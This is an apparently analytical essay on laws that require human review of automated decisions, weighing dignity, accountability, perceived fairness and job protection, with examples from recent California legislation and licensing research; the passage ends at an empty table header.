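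Huq argues that human decisions can themselves be degrading. A welfare applicant may have to reveal personal failings to a powerful stranger who ranks them in a few minutes and perhaps dislikes them. Some people would rather deal with a machine that doesn't judge them. Human discretion can also make outcomes depend on luck. After the Supreme Court made federal sentencing guidelines advisory in 2005, differences between judges' sentences grew sharply. Research Huq cites found that a defendant could receive six more months because they were assigned a harsh judge.

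Someone who accepts the strong form can answer that governments can train officials to be respectful, whereas no improvement would make a machine recognise a person. That answer protects the argument from Huq's examples, but it is unlikely to persuade anyone who doesn't already share the premise. The strong form also implies that most review laws are inadequate, because if a machine's decision is wrong in itself, a person has to make the decision from the start, not just approve it afterwards. Solove and Matsumi (2024) take a similar position, arguing that decisions about people involve moral and emotional considerations that algorithms may never be able to handle. But they also warn that people often do badly at reviewing an algorithm's output.

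A compromise would let each person choose between a human and a machine, since forcing a human decision on someone who prefers the machine is hard to justify as a way of respecting them. But the choice may not be voluntary if, for example, an agency offers a machine decision today or a human one in eight months. *Inalienable Due Process in an Age of AI* (2021) argues that vulnerable people should not be induced to give up basic rights, even if a calculation of overall welfare suggests that they would be better off. A right to choose therefore requires the human option to be about as quick and cheap as the automated one.

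In its weak form, the argument is only that people deserve to have someone listen to them and consider their circumstances. *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* bases this claim on two ideas of what contesting a decision expresses. One is that people are rational agents who can argue their own case, and the other is that they are social beings whose standing depends on how others treat them. Software that understood and answered an argument might be enough on the first view, but the second gives more reason to insist on a human listener.

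Huq replies that listening is often pointless because the law has already fixed which facts count. A driver who exceeds a 50-mile-an-hour limit gains nothing by explaining why. Listening still matters when the driver disputes the facts, since a speed camera may have photographed the wrong car. Huq also argues that if software leaves out a relevant fact, the remedy is to add it for everyone, not to make exceptions for those who complain.

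### A right to a well-calibrated machine

Huq proposes a right to a "well-calibrated" machine decision, which people could enforce in court, instead of a right to a human decision. Besides giving accurate probabilities, the software must not rely on flawed training data, must meet the industry's usual performance standards, and must respect due process, privacy and equality. Huq leaves the details for later work. Courts and regulators would enforce the right mainly by testing the whole system, so one successful challenge could help everyone the software misjudges.

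Systematic testing is well suited to errors that a reviewer of single cases can't see, such as a higher error rate for one racial group. It helps someone like Taylor less. A background check could meet every standard and still confuse a few people with strangers who have similar names. An audit based on a random sample would probably miss her file, while she could identify the mistake immediately. Huq accepts this consequence and argues that what matters is whether the system was flawed. He notes that even criminal trials tolerate some wrongful convictions, but criminal courts also hear appeals from the people they convict.

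The two rights are compatible. Kaminski and Urban want an individual right to contest in addition to regulation of the whole system, and Huq concedes that reviewing individual cases might help reveal wider problems. For example, if software were confusing people with similar names, an agency that recorded why appeals succeeded would soon notice. The case against a general right to a human decision is persuasive when the software makes predictions and has a good record, but people still need some way to correct errors in their own files.

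Huq also considers machines unsuitable where there is too little data, where nobody can define what the software should predict, or where the decision has an ethical component. Many court cases have an ethical component, so Huq would leave more decisions to people than the name of the proposed right suggests.

### Someone who can answer for the decision

When a serious decision wrongs someone, somebody should have to explain it, put it right and, if they were at fault, face consequences. Software can't meaningfully do this. Responsibility requires a person or an organisation with control over the system, which a reviewer of individual cases often lacks. It doesn't require a person to take part in each decision, though defenders of review conclude that it does. The head of an agency can answer for a system without having seen any case files, and a company can pay compensation for harm that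 no employee approved.

Assigning a reviewer can even weaken accountability. M.C. Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who had little control over a failure but takes the blame for it, which protects the technology and its makers. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

A much-discussed example is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs the events from the accident investigation. The car detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the collision. Its designers had not provided for people crossing outside a crosswalk, so for the next 4.1 seconds it switched between classifying the pedestrian as a vehicle, a bicycle and "other". The safety driver was looking down, allegedly at a phone,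 after 19 minutes with nothing to do. The car gave its first warning 0.2 seconds before impact, about as long as a person takes to react. Uber settled with the victim's family, while prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide, as Htin notes in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*.

A driver watching the road might have braked in time. But Uber had given the driver a task that people do badly, and only the driver faced criminal charges. Htin sees a similar problem for social workers who use predictive software. If they override the software and a child comes to harm, people blame them for ignoring the data, but if they follow it and it discriminates, people blame them for enforcing its bias.

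Chiodo and colleagues argue that this problem is partly built into the design of human review. Using concepts from the theory of computation, they distinguish three arrangements, which they illustrate with a route planner:

| Arrangement | What the person can do | Route planner |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial monitoring | Stop the process, but not otherwise affect the result | Accept or reject one route |
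| Endpoint action | Make one real choice, at the end | Choose among several routes |
| Involved interaction | Influence the process repeatedly, with no fixed limit | Discuss the trip, and perhaps end up taking a train |

Involved interaction gives people the most influence and the best chance of noticing a problem early. But the person's answers change what the software does next, and the software's questions change how the person thinks, so it is hard to tell who caused a mistake. This is easy to tell with endpoint action, because one person made the last choice. Chiodo and colleagues conclude that giving the human real influence unavoidably makes it harder to explain the result and assign responsibility for it.

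The argument for this trade-off rests on the structure of the three arrangements rather than a formal proof, and "unavoidable" may be too strong. The software in the model is deterministic, so an investigator with a full log could rerun it with one answer changed, but couldn't rerun the person, who might have answered later questions differently. The analysis still exposes a danger for lawmakers, because the reviewer who is easiest to blame may be the one who understood the decision least, having seen only a score and made one choice.

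For such cases, Chiodo and colleagues suggest dividing liability. British judges did this in 2006 for workers who had developed a cancer caused by asbestos after several employers exposed them to it. Nobody could tell which employer's asbestos had caused the disease, so each employer paid in proportion to the exposure it had caused. Within months, Parliament let victims of that cancer recover the full amount from any one employer, which could then seek contributions from the others. A similar rule for automated decisions would spare the victim from working out whether the reviewer, the agency or the developer was at fault.

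The accountability argument supports naming a senior person who has the power to change or stop the system and must answer for its overall record. It supports review of each case only if the reviewer has the authority, information and time to reach their own decision.

### What people accept as fair

Public institutions work better when people accept their decisions. The psychologist Tom Tyler has linked a sense of fair treatment by officials to greater willingness to obey the law, though Huq notes that other researchers have challenged the evidence. If people see machine decisions as unfair, a government might have reason to involve a person even if that makes the decisions less accurate. Flint, Michigan, lost accuracy this way in 2018, when residents pressured the city to stop using software that was very good at locating defective water pipes. The city went back to human judgement, which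 found far fewer.

Experiments confirm that people prefer human decisions, but their findings differ on why. *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, by the legal scholars Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia, found that Americans thought legal proceedings were fairer when led by a human judge than by an AI judge. The gap shrank when the AI held a hearing and gave decisions that were easier to understand. This gap seemed to come more from beliefs that a human judge would be more accurate and thorough than from a feeling that the AI had not let people speak. If so, the preference could fade as people learn that a machine errs less. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* likewise suggests that the public may eventually demand decisions by AI.

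Other results suggest that information about errors has less effect. In experiments published in 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey found that people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts became less willing to rely on it, even when they had seen it outperform a human. Participants seemed to lose confidence faster after a machine's mistake than after a person's. In a 2022 survey experiment, Ari Waldman and Kirsten Martin gave participants descriptions of public decisions that varied in importance, oversight and errors. Human involvement made algorithmic decisions seem more legitimate even when significant errors were likely, most of all for highly consequential decisions such as parole. But participants penalised human decision-makers more than algorithms for the same mistakes, though the 2015 study might suggest the opposite.

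Participants in these studies mostly answered questions about forecasts or imagined cases, and someone who has just lost a benefit may answer differently. The studies also measured whether people see a decision as legitimate, not whether it deserves their trust. If a human presence reassures people even when errors are likely, an agency can gain acceptance by appointing a reviewer who does nothing, so perceived legitimacy alone is a weak reason for review. It is a better reason for hearings and understandable explanations, which narrowed the gap in the robot court experiments and help the person affected whether or not they change public opinion.

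### Criminal punishment and lethal force

Besides predicting what someone will do, criminal punishment blames them for something they did. Huq illustrates why this matters with a philosopher's example of a laptop whose screensaver is blue 90 percent of the time. The owner, who is out, believes the screen is blue now, while a friend who walks past sees that it is. Both beliefs may be reasonable, but only the friend's depends on what is on the screen. Convicting someone because 90 percent of similar people are guilty would be like relying on the owner's belief, since the verdict would be the same whatever the defendant had done. Convicting people this way would also give them no incentive to obey the law.

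This objection applies to a kind of evidence rather than to machines, which can also examine video of the crime itself. The case for a human judge or jury has to rest on what a conviction means. Many philosophers hold that punishment expresses a community's condemnation, and it is hard to see how software could condemn anyone on a community's behalf. Deciding how much punishment someone deserves is also an ethical judgement of the kind Huq would leave to people. Both points support having a human decide from the start, with software at most supplying evidence, rather than having a judge merely approve a machine's sentence.

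Decisions to use lethal force raise the same questions, but the people killed cannot appeal. If an autonomous weapon killed fewer civilians than soldiers do, insisting on a human decision for the sake of dignity would lead to more civilian deaths, and the people the weapon would have spared might not care whether a human or a machine made the decision. Accountability is a stronger reason for human control, because the laws of war require commanders to judge whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive. Huq adds that the friction of having a person approve each drone strike may reduce the number of strikes. If that didn't seriously harm the war effort, there could plausibly be an obligation to keep the person. This benefit would disappear if operators approved targets in seconds.

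Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in November 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to the White House's account of their meeting in Lima. The statement doesn't cover other weapons, so it leaves open whether a person should approve each drone strike or only supervise the system that chooses the targets.

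## How review requirements protect jobs, and whether they should

A review requirement keeps reviewers employed even if they don't make decisions more accurate, fair or accountable. If a law sets how much human work goes into each decision, employers have to keep paying for that work even after software makes it unnecessary. The number of jobs protected depends on how much time the law requires people to spend on each decision.

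Suppose a company makes one million automated decisions a year and the law requires a person to spend five minutes reviewing each. The reviews take about 83,000 hours, or 50 full-time jobs. At $40 an hour, they cost $3.3 million a year, or $3.33 per decision and about $67,000 per job. If people spent half an hour on each decision before the software arrived, there were 300 jobs, and the rule saves a sixth of them. If the law requires only a five-second signature, the rule saves less than one job and is also a poor safeguard.

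A company initially pays for the required review itself, but it can pass much of the cost on to customers if its competitors face the same rule. A public agency passes the cost on to taxpayers or makes applicants wait longer.

The reviewers gain less than their wages, because most of them could eventually find other work. A reviewer whose next-best job pays $30 an hour gains $10 an hour from the rule. Together, the 50 reviewers gain about $830,000 a year, while everyone else pays $3.3 million. The remaining $2.5 million is roughly the value of the work they would have done elsewhere, which is lost unless the reviews are useful. If the reviewers would not have found other work, they gain nearly the whole wage, and the rule mostly moves money from customers to workers.

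A next-best wage of $30 is a plausible guess for experienced staff. Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan found in 1993 that long-serving Pennsylvania workers who lost their jobs in mass layoffs still earned about 25 percent less than expected several years later.

On these figures, each review has to prevent losses worth $3.33 to be justified if only the people affected by the decisions count. Counting the reviewers' gain of 83 cents per decision lowers that amount to $2.50. Job protection can therefore justify a review that is slightly too expensive as a safeguard alone, but not one that prevents no losses.

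### How the law reserves work for people

Legislators can require human work without mentioning review. *Human-by-Law* (Rinehart, 2026) lists five ways American law reserves roles for people. The last column below is an inference about what determines the number of jobs in each case.

| What the law settles | Example | What determines the number of jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Who may act | Only a licensed attorney may practise law | How broadly the law defines the activity |
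| Whether people must be involved | Two crew members on a freight train | The staffing level in the rule |
| Who decides | A doctor makes the final diagnosis after software has summarised the evidence | Time per decision, which the law seldom sets |
| Who controls the machine | A pilot and copilot on an airliner that often flies on automatic systems | The number of machines in use |
| Who bears responsibility | A corporate officer certifies the company's filings | Very little, since one officer can sign for a whole company |

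Staffing rules protect jobs most directly. Rinehart quotes a Rhode Island requirement that grocery stores have "one staffed checkout for every three self-checkouts operating". A store that runs nine self-checkouts must staff three ordinary ones, even if nobody is queuing at them. The rule works like a tax on each machine equal to a third of a cashier's wages. The cashiers don't have to check anything the machines do, though they give customers who dislike self-checkout an alternative.

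Other laws forbid replacing workers with machines. *Evaluating Trends and Challenges in State Regulation of Workplace Technologies* (Khan and Bernhardt, 2025) reports that by late 2025 Illinois had barred AI from replacing mental health workers and community college faculty. Nevada had done the same for mental health counsellors in schools, and Long Beach, California, had limited the number of automated checkouts in shops.

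### Four California laws

Between June and September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed four bills of this kind. Each had a different labour union as its sponsor, which in California means the union promoted the bill and worked with the legislator who introduced it. The California Federation of Labor Unions (2026) lists the sponsors as the California Faculty Association (SB 928), the teachers' union CFT (AB 2148), the California Nurses Association (AB 1979) and the Communications Workers of America, or CWA (AB 1609).

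Under the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 928* (2026), the instructor of record for a California State University course must be a person who meets the university's requirements for faculty, as must every other faculty employee, including librarians, counsellors and coaches. Staff may still use AI tools. The law doesn't limit class sizes, so the university could have one lecturer teach more students and use software for the marking. In Senator Sabrina Cervantes' *Cervantes’ Bill to Prevent California State University Faculty from Being Replaced*, the faculty union's president says the law will "protect faculty jobs, preserve academic integrity" and ensure that students learn from educators who know them.

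AB 2148 defines a public school employee, and a contractor performing services in a public school, as a "natural person", according to GovBuddy's *AB 2148* (2026). Local News Matters' *New California law ensures K-12 students are being taught by humans* (2026) reports that the bill began with much broader limits on educational technology, but legislators cut them because of concerns about how schools would implement them. The main example in CFT's *AB 2148 Sponsor Letter* is a pair of private schools, called Alpha Schools, that the union says replaced every teacher with technology, but the law applies only to public schools. It also sets no minimum number of staff and doesn't stop a school district from buying software that does part of employees' work.

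AB 1979 started as a review requirement but was weakened before it became law. According to the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026), the April version would have barred clinical decisions based solely on software and required a licensed professional to exercise independent judgement when "reviewing and approving" decisions based on its output. The law that Newsom signed, reproduced in full in GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026), does not require anyone to review each output. It requires clinics and hospitals to take "reasonable steps" to ensure that licensed staff retain the ability to exercise independent judgement when software informs a patient's care. The California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker* lists the association as neutral on the amended bill.

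The part of AB 1979 most likely to preserve jobs bars a clinic from letting AI perform licensed work independently or direct unlicensed staff who perform it. The ban on directing unlicensed staff stops a hospital from replacing a nurse with a cheaper assistant who follows the software's instructions. This protects patients if the assistant would miss things a nurse would notice, but it protects only the nurse's job if the assistant and the software together would do the work equally well.

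AB 1609 gives customers access to a person. It applies to businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue but exempts some services, such as hospitals' health care communications. According to GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026), when a customer asks for a human agent, the business must make a good-faith effort to connect them within 15 minutes or offer an appointment within one business day. "Commercially reasonable" standards designed to achieve compliance count as good faith. Only public prosecutors can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one.

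An earlier version set a five-minute limit. Reason Foundation's *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026) called such limits too rigid, and in CalChamber's *AB 1609 (Zbur) Customer Service Chatbots* (2026) a business coalition warned of "massive costs". A short deadline requires many more agents than the average call volume suggests, because the business has to staff for its busiest hours. The option of an appointment lets it spread the work out.

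CWA says the law will protect its members' jobs and spare customers from dealing endlessly with automated systems. But the agents can be contractors and can work anywhere in the world. A federal bill that CWA also supports is aimed more directly at protecting American jobs. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Customer service chatbots* (2026), the bill would require agents to disclose their location and would let customers ask for a transfer to a call centre in the United States.

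The number of jobs AB 1609 preserves depends on how many customers ask for a person. In one company's survey of 594 consumers, which the committee cites, 81 percent said they would rather wait at least a minute for a person than deal with an AI assistant immediately. If chatbots improve and fewer people ask, the law will preserve fewer jobs. It therefore protects jobs less than a five-minute rule, but businesses mostly pay for help that somebody wants.

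### What occupational licensing suggests

Most laws against replacing workers with AI are so new that economists have few measurements of their effects on wages or prices. But economists have studied occupational licensing, the requirement to get a government's permission to do a particular job, for decades. More than a fifth of American workers need a licence. Janna Johnson reviewed the research for the winter 2026 issue of the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* and concluded that licensing raises both wages and prices, and that in at least some cases its costs exceed its benefits (reproduced in Taylor 2026, *Winter 2026 Journal of Economic Perspectives Freely Available Online*). Workers who already have a licence gain from the higher wages, so they have a strong incentive to seek stricter rules. Johnson adds that the data are too limited, and licensing rules too varied, for the research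 to give much guidance on how to design them.

*A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States* (Kleiner and Soltas, 2022) gives the most detailed estimates of gains and losses. It compares occupations that some states license and others don't, such as dental assistants and opticians. Full licensing of an occupation in a state, compared with none, raised wages by 15 percent and cut employment by 29 percent. It reduced the occupation's total benefit to workers and customers by about 12 percent. Workers bore about 70 percent of that loss, because higher wages made up for only about 60 percent of the cost of the required training. Customers valued the licensed service more, which offset about 80 percent of the price increase.

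These losses may not apply to doctors or lawyers, whom every state licenses. Kleiner and Soltas estimate that customers value licensing much more in such occupations, enough to make it beneficial overall.

Edward Timmons, quoted in Econlib's *Timmons on Occupational Licensing*, is harsher about licensing as a whole and thinks its costs "very likely outweigh its benefits". Whether they do depends largely on whether licensing improves quality, and studies of that have had mixed results. The Institute for Justice's *Appendix C* lists a study in which licensing improved real estate brokers' consumer complaint records, and others that found no effect of regulation on dental health or of teacher certification on pupils' test scores. The institute campaigns against licensing, so its selection may not be neutral.

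Licensing raises pay by making an occupation harder to enter, which leaves fewer people in it, whereas a review requirement pushes employment up by increasing the labour each decision needs. The 29 percent fall in employment is therefore not evidence of what a five-minute rule would do. The licensing evidence applies more directly when a law requires a licensed reviewer, as many health laws do, because the rule then adds work for an occupation that can't grow quickly.

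The history of licensing also helps explain why such rules pass. *The Origins and Evolution of Occupational Licensing in the United States* (Carollo, Hicks and colleagues, 2025) traces licensing laws for more than 250 occupations from 1870 to 2020. States were more likely to license work in which mistakes could seriously harm customers, which fits the official justification. But they were also more likely to regulate an occupation when immigration brought it more competition. In nine large occupations, the chance that a state regulated the work rose by more than 20 percentage points within five years after a state professional association formed. States seldom repealed licensing laws, and they eventually replaced more than half of the milder rules with full licensing.

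Organised workers proposed all four California laws too. The California Faculty Association has given at least $3.4 million to candidates for state office since 2020, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Cal State faculty push to prevent AI tools from replacing them*. Sponsorship is more mixed elsewhere. Khan and Bernhardt found that civil society groups, not unions, sponsored many of the human-in-the-loop bills they reviewed.

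### The case for protecting jobs

Frank Pasquale, who argues that professionals with software outperform either alone, also defends protecting professionals' position. The first principle of his book *New Laws of Robotics* (2020) is that AI should complement professionals, not replace them. Pasquale and Vaheesan argue in *The Uneasy Case Against Occupational Licensing (Part 1)* that employers have gained power over wages as unions have declined, and that limiting entry to an occupation is one of the few ways left for workers to regain some of it. They add that higher pay may attract more committed people, and ask whether a town is better off with 100 hairdressers who earn $10,000 a year than with 50 who earn $20,000.

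The example leaves out what the other 50 hairdressers do, and the customers who can no longer get an appointment. Kleiner and Soltas's results suggest that workers as a group often lose from such limits. But much of their loss comes from the training that a licence requires. A rule that keeps existing staff as reviewers needn't require new training, so Pasquale and Vaheesan's argument may fit review requirements better than it fits licensing.

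Required reviewers also have bargaining power that few other workers have. If a company can't legally issue a decision unless a person reviews it, a strike by 50 reviewers can stop a million decisions. The reviewers can use that threat to get a share of what the software saves. A strike would also leave customers without decisions, which is why employers object to the rule even when the reviewers' wages are modest.

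The argument that workers need time to adjust is stronger. A company can install software in a few months, while a 50-year-old claims examiner may need years to find comparable work. The problem is worse when a whole occupation loses work at once, because the displaced workers compete for the same jobs and drive down the wage they can earn elsewhere. In the example, if that wage fell from $30 to $10, the reviewers' gain from the rule would triple to $2.5 million. This supports a temporary rule that lasts only until the people who needed time have found other work or retired.

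Work also gives people a routine, colleagues and a sense of being useful, and unemployment benefits don't replace these. That is a serious reason to protect a teacher's or a nurse's job, but a weaker reason to protect the job of approving software's output every five minutes, especially if the reviewer knows that the software is usually right and that the job exists only because the law requires it.

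### The case against

Customers pay for protected jobs through higher prices, regardless of what they can afford. In the example, a poor applicant and a rich one each pay an extra $3.33. That is a small amount for one decision, but an applicant's household also pays for protected work in shops, banks and clinics.

Review requirements can also slow service, particularly if only licensed professionals may do the reviewing. American medicine already has a shortage of them. Conversable Economist, economist Timothy Taylor's blog, quotes research by Joshua Gottlieb and Sean Nicholson showing that first-year places at traditional medical schools grew by 34 percent from 1980 to 2025, while the population over 64 grew by 140 percent. The United States has 2.7 practising physicians per 1,000 people, against an average of 3.8 in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. A doctor who must spend five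 minutes reviewing each output has that much less time for patients.

Protecting jobs can also reduce safety. Suppose the software in the example gets 1 percent of its million decisions wrong, and reviewers catch half of those errors but wrongly override 1 percent of the correct decisions. They fix 5,000 decisions and spoil 9,900, so 4,900 more people get a wrong answer than without review. The wage bill for the 50 jobs doesn't include the harm to those people.

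A legislature could avoid much of this harm even if it were determined to keep all 50 reviewers. They could spend 50 minutes on each of the riskiest 100,000 decisions instead of five minutes on every decision. They would have time to phone an applicant or open the original records, and they couldn't make any of the other 900,000 decisions worse. A legislature that wants to protect jobs can therefore require a level of staffing and let the reviewers work where they are useful.

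Finally, the rule helps people who already have the protected jobs more than it helps anyone else. People who never worked as reviewers pay the higher prices without earning the wage. If the job requires a licence, outsiders can lose pay too. The Cato Institute's *Occupational licensing* reports that a rise of 10 percentage points in the share of licensed workers is associated with earnings 1.6 to 2.3 percent lower in occupations that use similar skills, probably because people kept out of one occupation by licensing crowd into others. The link is stronger for women, Black workers and foreign-born Hispanic workers. Cato favours free markets, and the association doesn't prove that licensing caused the lower pay.

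### Other ways to help the same workers

Governments can help the 50 reviewers without adding work to a million decisions. The table compares some options, again assuming that the reviewers earn $40 an hour and could earn $30 elsewhere. The terms of each policy are invented.

| Policy | Cost | Who pays first | What the workers get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five minutes of review per decision | $3.3 million every year | The employer | Their present jobs, while the rule lasts |
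| 60 days' notice of layoff | At most $0.55 million, once | The employer | Time to look for work |
| Wage insurance: half the lost pay for two years | $0.83 million in total | The government | $5 an hour on top of the new wage |
| Retraining at $10,000 each | $0.5 million, once | The government | New skills, but no guaranteed job |
| Tax credit of $10 an hour | $0.83 million every year | The government | Their present jobs, if the employer still finds them worth $30 an hour |

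Requiring employers to give notice of layoffs costs the public the least and keeps governments informed about job losses, but it does little for workers whose skills no other employer wants. American federal law already requires 60 days' notice of many large layoffs. According to the California Federation of Labor Unions, California's SB 951, which Newsom signed on the same day as AB 1979, adds information about AI-caused layoffs to the required notices and directs the state to study AI's effect on hiring.

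Wage insurance addresses the loss of pay itself by topping up the earnings of people who take a new job at a lower wage, which also encourages them to return to work quickly. Benjamin Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive studied an American scheme for workers who had lost jobs to foreign trade, comparing those just above and just below its minimum age of 50. Eligible workers found jobs sooner and earned more over the following years, and the extra taxes and lower benefit payments covered the scheme's cost. This is good evidence that wage insurance helps people who can find another job at lower pay, but the results may not carry over to an economy in which AI is shrinking many occupations at once.

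Retraining has a more uncertain record, partly because someone has to guess which skills employers will want. Denmark combines it with income support and rules that let companies lay people off cheaply, an approach called "flexicurity". Conversable Economist's *Laying Off Workers* (2026) cites a study by Coatanlem and Coste in which restructuring a company costs no more in Denmark, Sweden or Switzerland than in the United States. According to the blog, companies have less reason to invest in new products where restructuring is expensive, because they can't easily change course if a product fails. Strict review requirements could similarly discourage companies from developing better software.

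A tax credit is the closest substitute for a review requirement, because it keeps people in their current jobs. On 31 August 2026, California's legislature passed AB 2222, which would give local news organisations a refundable credit, paid even if the employer owes no tax. The credit would cover both hiring and retaining journalists, according to Rebuild Local News' *California Legislature Passes Nation’s Largest Proposed Investment in Community News*. It is projected to cost about $40 million a year, which the legislature planned to raise by ending corporate tax breaks for executive pay above $1 million, according to Livermore Vine's *Significant journalism bill nears the finish line* (2026). Livermore Vine's publisher expected to receive about $400,000 and wanted to spend it on more reporters.

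Some of the money from such a credit goes to employers who would have kept their staff anyway. But employers still have no reason to keep a worker who adds much less than they cost after the subsidy, whereas a review requirement keeps jobs whether or not they are useful. The cost of the credit is also visible, so legislators can compare spending $40 million on reporters with spending it on something else. The four California laws on replacement by AI appropriated no money, and their main costs fall on universities, schools, clinics and businesses.

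For a union, that difference can be a good reason to prefer the requirement. A legislature can cut wage insurance or a tax credit when money is short, but a rule that a person must do the work stays in force until there are enough votes to repeal it. Workers who doubt that the promised support will last can reasonably ask for the more expensive protection.

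## How to tell the two motives apart

Laws that require a person to take part in automated decisions tend to win support both from people who fear bad decisions and from people whose jobs the laws would protect. The economist Bruce Yandle named such alliances "bootleggers and Baptists" in 1983, after American laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaigned for the laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, liked them because their legal competitors had to close.

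Yandle reviewed proposed regulations for the federal government in the 1970s and expected companies to oppose the costly ones. But some industry representatives feared that the reviewers would get rid of those rules, Yandle recalls in *Bootleggers and Baptists*. Yandle concluded that industry and labour both look to regulation for protection from competition and technological change. *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999) argues that lasting social regulation needs both kinds of supporter. The moral argument gives politicians a reason they can state in public, and the group that profits helps pay for the campaign.

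Khan finds broad coalitions behind American human-in-the-loop bills too, including professional associations, civil society organisations and consumer groups. But these allies are harder to tell apart than Yandle's. A nurse who wants a person to check the software may worry about both patients and keeping a job, and perhaps even the nurse can't say which matters more. The justifications are easier to separate, because lawmakers can ask what a rule would do for patients and for nurses, whatever its sponsors' motives.

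### Why a sponsor's support proves little

A union has reason to support a rule that keeps its members employed whether or not the rule protects anyone else, so its support is weak evidence of whether the rule improves safety. The people who do a job are often the first to see where software fails, but they also have the most to lose from its adoption. For example, the hotline screeners in Allegheny County who resisted wrong risk scores would have been excellent witnesses to the software's errors, but they also had an interest in protecting their jobs.

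A rule can also enrich a group and still do what its public supporters want. In the early 1990s, American courts and regulators closed millions of acres of federal forest to logging to protect the northern spotted owl. The owls got more protected habitat, and the timber company Weyerhaeuser, which owned forest of its own, profited from the higher lumber prices. Yandle notes that the company's earnings in one quarter were 81 percent higher than a year before.

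A safety argument doesn't show that a rule is good, because people who want to protect jobs need such an argument to persuade everyone else. According to *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018), which arguments succeed can vary greatly from one administration to the next. Opponents of a rule have interests too. A company that sells claims software gains if nobody has to review the output, so its warnings about cost deserve the same caution as a union's warnings about safety.

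Statements against the speaker's own interest are more informative. For example, a union might accept an exemption for software that passes a trial, or a software company might ask for review of its own product. The company may still want the rule for selfish reasons, though, because its smaller rivals couldn't afford to comply.

### Two counterfactual tests

Two hypothetical questions can show whether someone supports a human-review rule to protect jobs, to catch errors, or both. The first is whether they would drop the rule if every worker affected by it could move to an equally good job at the same pay. If so, they wanted it at least partly to protect jobs. The second is whether they would drop it if a fair trial had shown the machine to be safer without a reviewer. If so, they wanted it at least partly to catch errors.

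| Still wanted if the workers had equally good jobs? | Still wanted if the machine were safer alone? | What justifies the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Catching errors |
| No | Yes | Protecting jobs |
| No | No | Both together, since neither is enough alone |
| Yes | Yes | Either one alone, or something else, such as the right to be heard |

If both answers are yes, it helps to suppose both that the workers lose nothing and that the machine is safer alone. A person who still wants the rule must have another reason, such as giving claimants a hearing or holding an official responsible for the result.

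For the test about jobs, the imagined job has to match the old one in everything the worker values, not just pay. A teacher who turns down an equally paid office job may just prefer teaching.

People can answer hypothetical questions however they like, so legislators can learn more by making real offers. They could propose replacing the rule with a wage guarantee, or exempting any software that passes an independent trial. A sponsor who accepts the wage guarantee and stops talking about safety was probably more concerned about pay. A refusal is harder to interpret, because a union may doubt that the guarantee would last, and a patients' group may not trust whoever would run the trial.

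### Signs in the text of a rule

Yandle observes that people who profit from a regulation usually support it because of its details. Bootleggers wanted a ban on Sunday alcohol sales, but a ban on Sunday drinking would not have helped them. The 1977 Clean Air Act required new coal-fired power plants to install scrubbers, which remove pollution from smoke, even if a plant burned clean coal. Producers of dirtier coal in the eastern United States were delighted, because a limit on emissions would have let plants buy cleaner western coal instead.

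Likewise, a limit on wrong decisions lets an agency choose between more reviewers and better software, while a required number of reviewers removes that choice. The table lists this and other features that can help distinguish a safeguard from job protection, and how each can mislead.

| Part of the rule | Suggests a safeguard | Suggests job protection | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it fixes | A maximum error rate | A number of staff or hours | If disasters are too rare to measure, a fixed crew may be the only workable safeguard |
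| Exemption | Software that passes a stated test needs no reviewer | No evidence can end the requirement | The test may be impossible to pass; a right to be heard doesn't depend on accuracy, so it needs no exemption |
| Who may review | Anyone who can show the skill | Members of one occupation | A licence may be the best available proof of skill; an open rule may let in untrained staff |
| Reviewer's power | Can change the outcome | Can only sign | Power to block decisions also strengthens staff in pay talks; someone whose role is to explain a decision doesn't need it |
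| Expiry date | The rule lapses unless new evidence supports it | The rule is permanent | Temporary job protection has an expiry date too; some safeguards, such as hearings, have lasting reasons |

One example from Khan is a 2025 Kentucky law on public agencies, which makes the need for human review depend on the level of risk or how the software is used. A legislature mainly interested in protecting jobs would have little reason to exempt low-risk decisions, which may be the most numerous.

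The other example is SB 1011, a 2026 California bill on critical infrastructure, which would give workers "unimpeded authority" to override an AI model. An earlier version would also have barred companies from using performance measures that might pressure workers to accept the model's recommendations. That clause would have helped reviewers exercise independent judgement without requiring companies to employ more reviewers. But it would also have made their jobs more pleasant, so it doesn't prove that the motive was purely to provide a safeguard.

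Yandle treats stricter rules for newcomers than for existing producers as another clue. A law that requires checks on software but none on clerks who make more mistakes would be an example. The difference can be justified, though, because a fault in one program can affect every case in the state, as it did in Michigan, while a clerk's misunderstanding affects only that clerk's cases.

### Keeping two accounts

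A rule's text gives clues to its purpose, but whether the rule is justified depends on its effects, which are easier to judge in two separate assessments.

The safeguard account covers the people affected by the decisions. It includes the losses that review prevents, the harm from wrongful overrides and the full cost of review, including reviewers' wages, because applicants, customers or taxpayers usually end up paying for it. The jobs account covers what workers gain, which is their pay as reviewers minus what they could earn elsewhere and minus any losses to other workers. Protection against wrongful dismissal by software belongs in the safeguard account, because the dismissed worker is a person affected by a decision.

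Without this separation, supporters of review can easily count wages as a benefit. In the earlier example of a million decisions a year, a five-minute review costs $3.33 per decision, nearly all of it wages. If supporters also list those wages as a gain to the economy, the two entries cancel, and any review that prevents even a cent of harm seems worthwhile. But the reviewers gain only $0.83 per decision compared with their next-best jobs.

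The next table shows how the accounts change with the value of the review, meaning the losses it prevents minus the harm from wrongful overrides. All amounts are per decision.

| Value of the review | Safeguard account | Jobs account | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
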